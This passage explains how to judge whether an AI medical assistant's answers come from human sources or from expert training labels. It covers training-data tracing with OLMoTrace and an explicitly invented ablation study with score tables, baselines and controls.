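
Looking up the answer in the training data would be simpler, but most commercial developers don't give access to theirs. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo models, and *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) traces a model's outputs back to that data, which contains trillions of tokens.

A long, distinctive match between a model's answer and a human-written document is good evidence that a human source already contained the answer. This is often enough to refute a claim of discovery, whether or not the model used that document. But a match in wording doesn't prove that the model learned the fact there. If a medical answer shares a sentence with a textbook and a forum post, the model may have learned the fact from either, or from many other pages that word it differently. Common phrases will also match unrelated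 documents.

Failing to find a match is weaker evidence, because the source may be a paraphrase or in another language, and an inference from two papers has no single source. Tracing also works badly for expert ratings. When a physician gives one reply four points and another nine, that judgement changes the model without adding a sentence that researchers could find later. They would need the record of who rated what.

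Other methods estimate how much less likely an answer would have been without a particular document. They come closer to showing whether the document caused the answer, but the estimates are approximate for large models, and removing one document rarely matters if hundreds of others contain the same fact. Retraining the model without all the documents that contain the fact is a more direct test, but it takes much more compute.

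### An invented study of expert labels

Suppose researchers persuade a developer to train two versions of a medical assistant, one with its usual expert labels and one without them. They give the versions to comparable groups of non-experts, who answer four-option questions. The developer writes new questions after the cut-off date, and the answers are facts physicians already know.

| Who answers | Score |
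|---|---|
| People alone, average | 50% |
| People alone, pooled | 60% |
| People with the assistant trained without expert labels | 62% |
| People with the full assistant | 75% |

People with the full assistant score 15 points higher than the pooled labellers. Without the expert data, the lead shrinks to two points, so 13 of the 15 points depend on that data. The remaining two may be due to chance. If each group answers 500 different questions, the margin of error on the difference is about six points, and the researchers would need roughly 4,600 questions per group to reduce that margin to two points.

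The AI-alone scores help explain the 13-point difference between the groups. Suppose the full assistant scores 65% by itself and the other version 45%. People who score 50% on four-option questions know about a third of the answers, so the deferral baselines are 76.7% and 63.3%. Both groups score slightly below their baselines. The results don't require people and the assistant to have worked out any answers together, and the difference between the groups is about what we would expect from a better assistant.

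But removing the expert labels also leaves the assistant with less training. It may have become worse at following instructions or asking for missing details, which any good set of examples could have taught it. The researchers therefore need a third version, trained with all the expert labels but without an equal number of non-expert examples. If people score 74% with this version, removing that many examples lowers the score by only one point, and the other 12 of the 13 points are specific to the expert data. If they score 64%, removing the non-expert examples lowers the score by 11 points, and only two points are specific to the expert data.

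The expert and non-expert examples removed should match in subject and length as well as number. If the expert examples are long medical conversations and the non-expert ones are short requests for recipes, the comparison can't separate the effect of expertise from the effects of subject and length. A stricter test would keep every medical question and replace the experts' answers with non-experts' answers to the same questions.

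Even with these versions, "depends on the expert data" could mean either that experts supplied the missing facts or that they taught the assistant to use medical knowledge from its pretraining. To separate the two, the researchers could compare the versions on test questions about facts that appear in none of the expert examples. The experts mostly elicited knowledge if the full assistant keeps its lead on those questions, and probably taught the facts directly if it doesn't. Both versions learned from medical text in pretraining, so the study can't measure everything that experts contributed.

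### When the developer discloses nothing

An outsider who has only the full assistant can measure the 50%, the 60% and the 75%, test the assistant alone, calculate the deferral baseline and write new questions. These steps are enough to establish whether the assistant helps people and whether the people add anything to it. But without the other versions of the assistant, the outsider can't tell how much each source contributed to the 15 points. The expert labels may account for all of them or none.

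The outsider can narrow this down if the developer has released the model as it was before post-training. If that model, with a good prompt, scores 65% alone, it didn't need expert labels to get there. If it scores 45%, post-training made a difference, but the gain may have come from experts, from other examples or from better instruction-following. The outsider could also run the full comparison on an open model with public post-training data. That would give a clear answer for the open model and a reasonable guess about the commercial one, which may have learned from far more expert work.

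If the developer doesn't say whether experts trained the model, an outsider can't assume either answer. The outsider can still report that non-experts scored 75% with this assistant. But to claim that non-experts could have supervised a model to that level without experts, someone would have to show that no expert had already supervised this one to that level.
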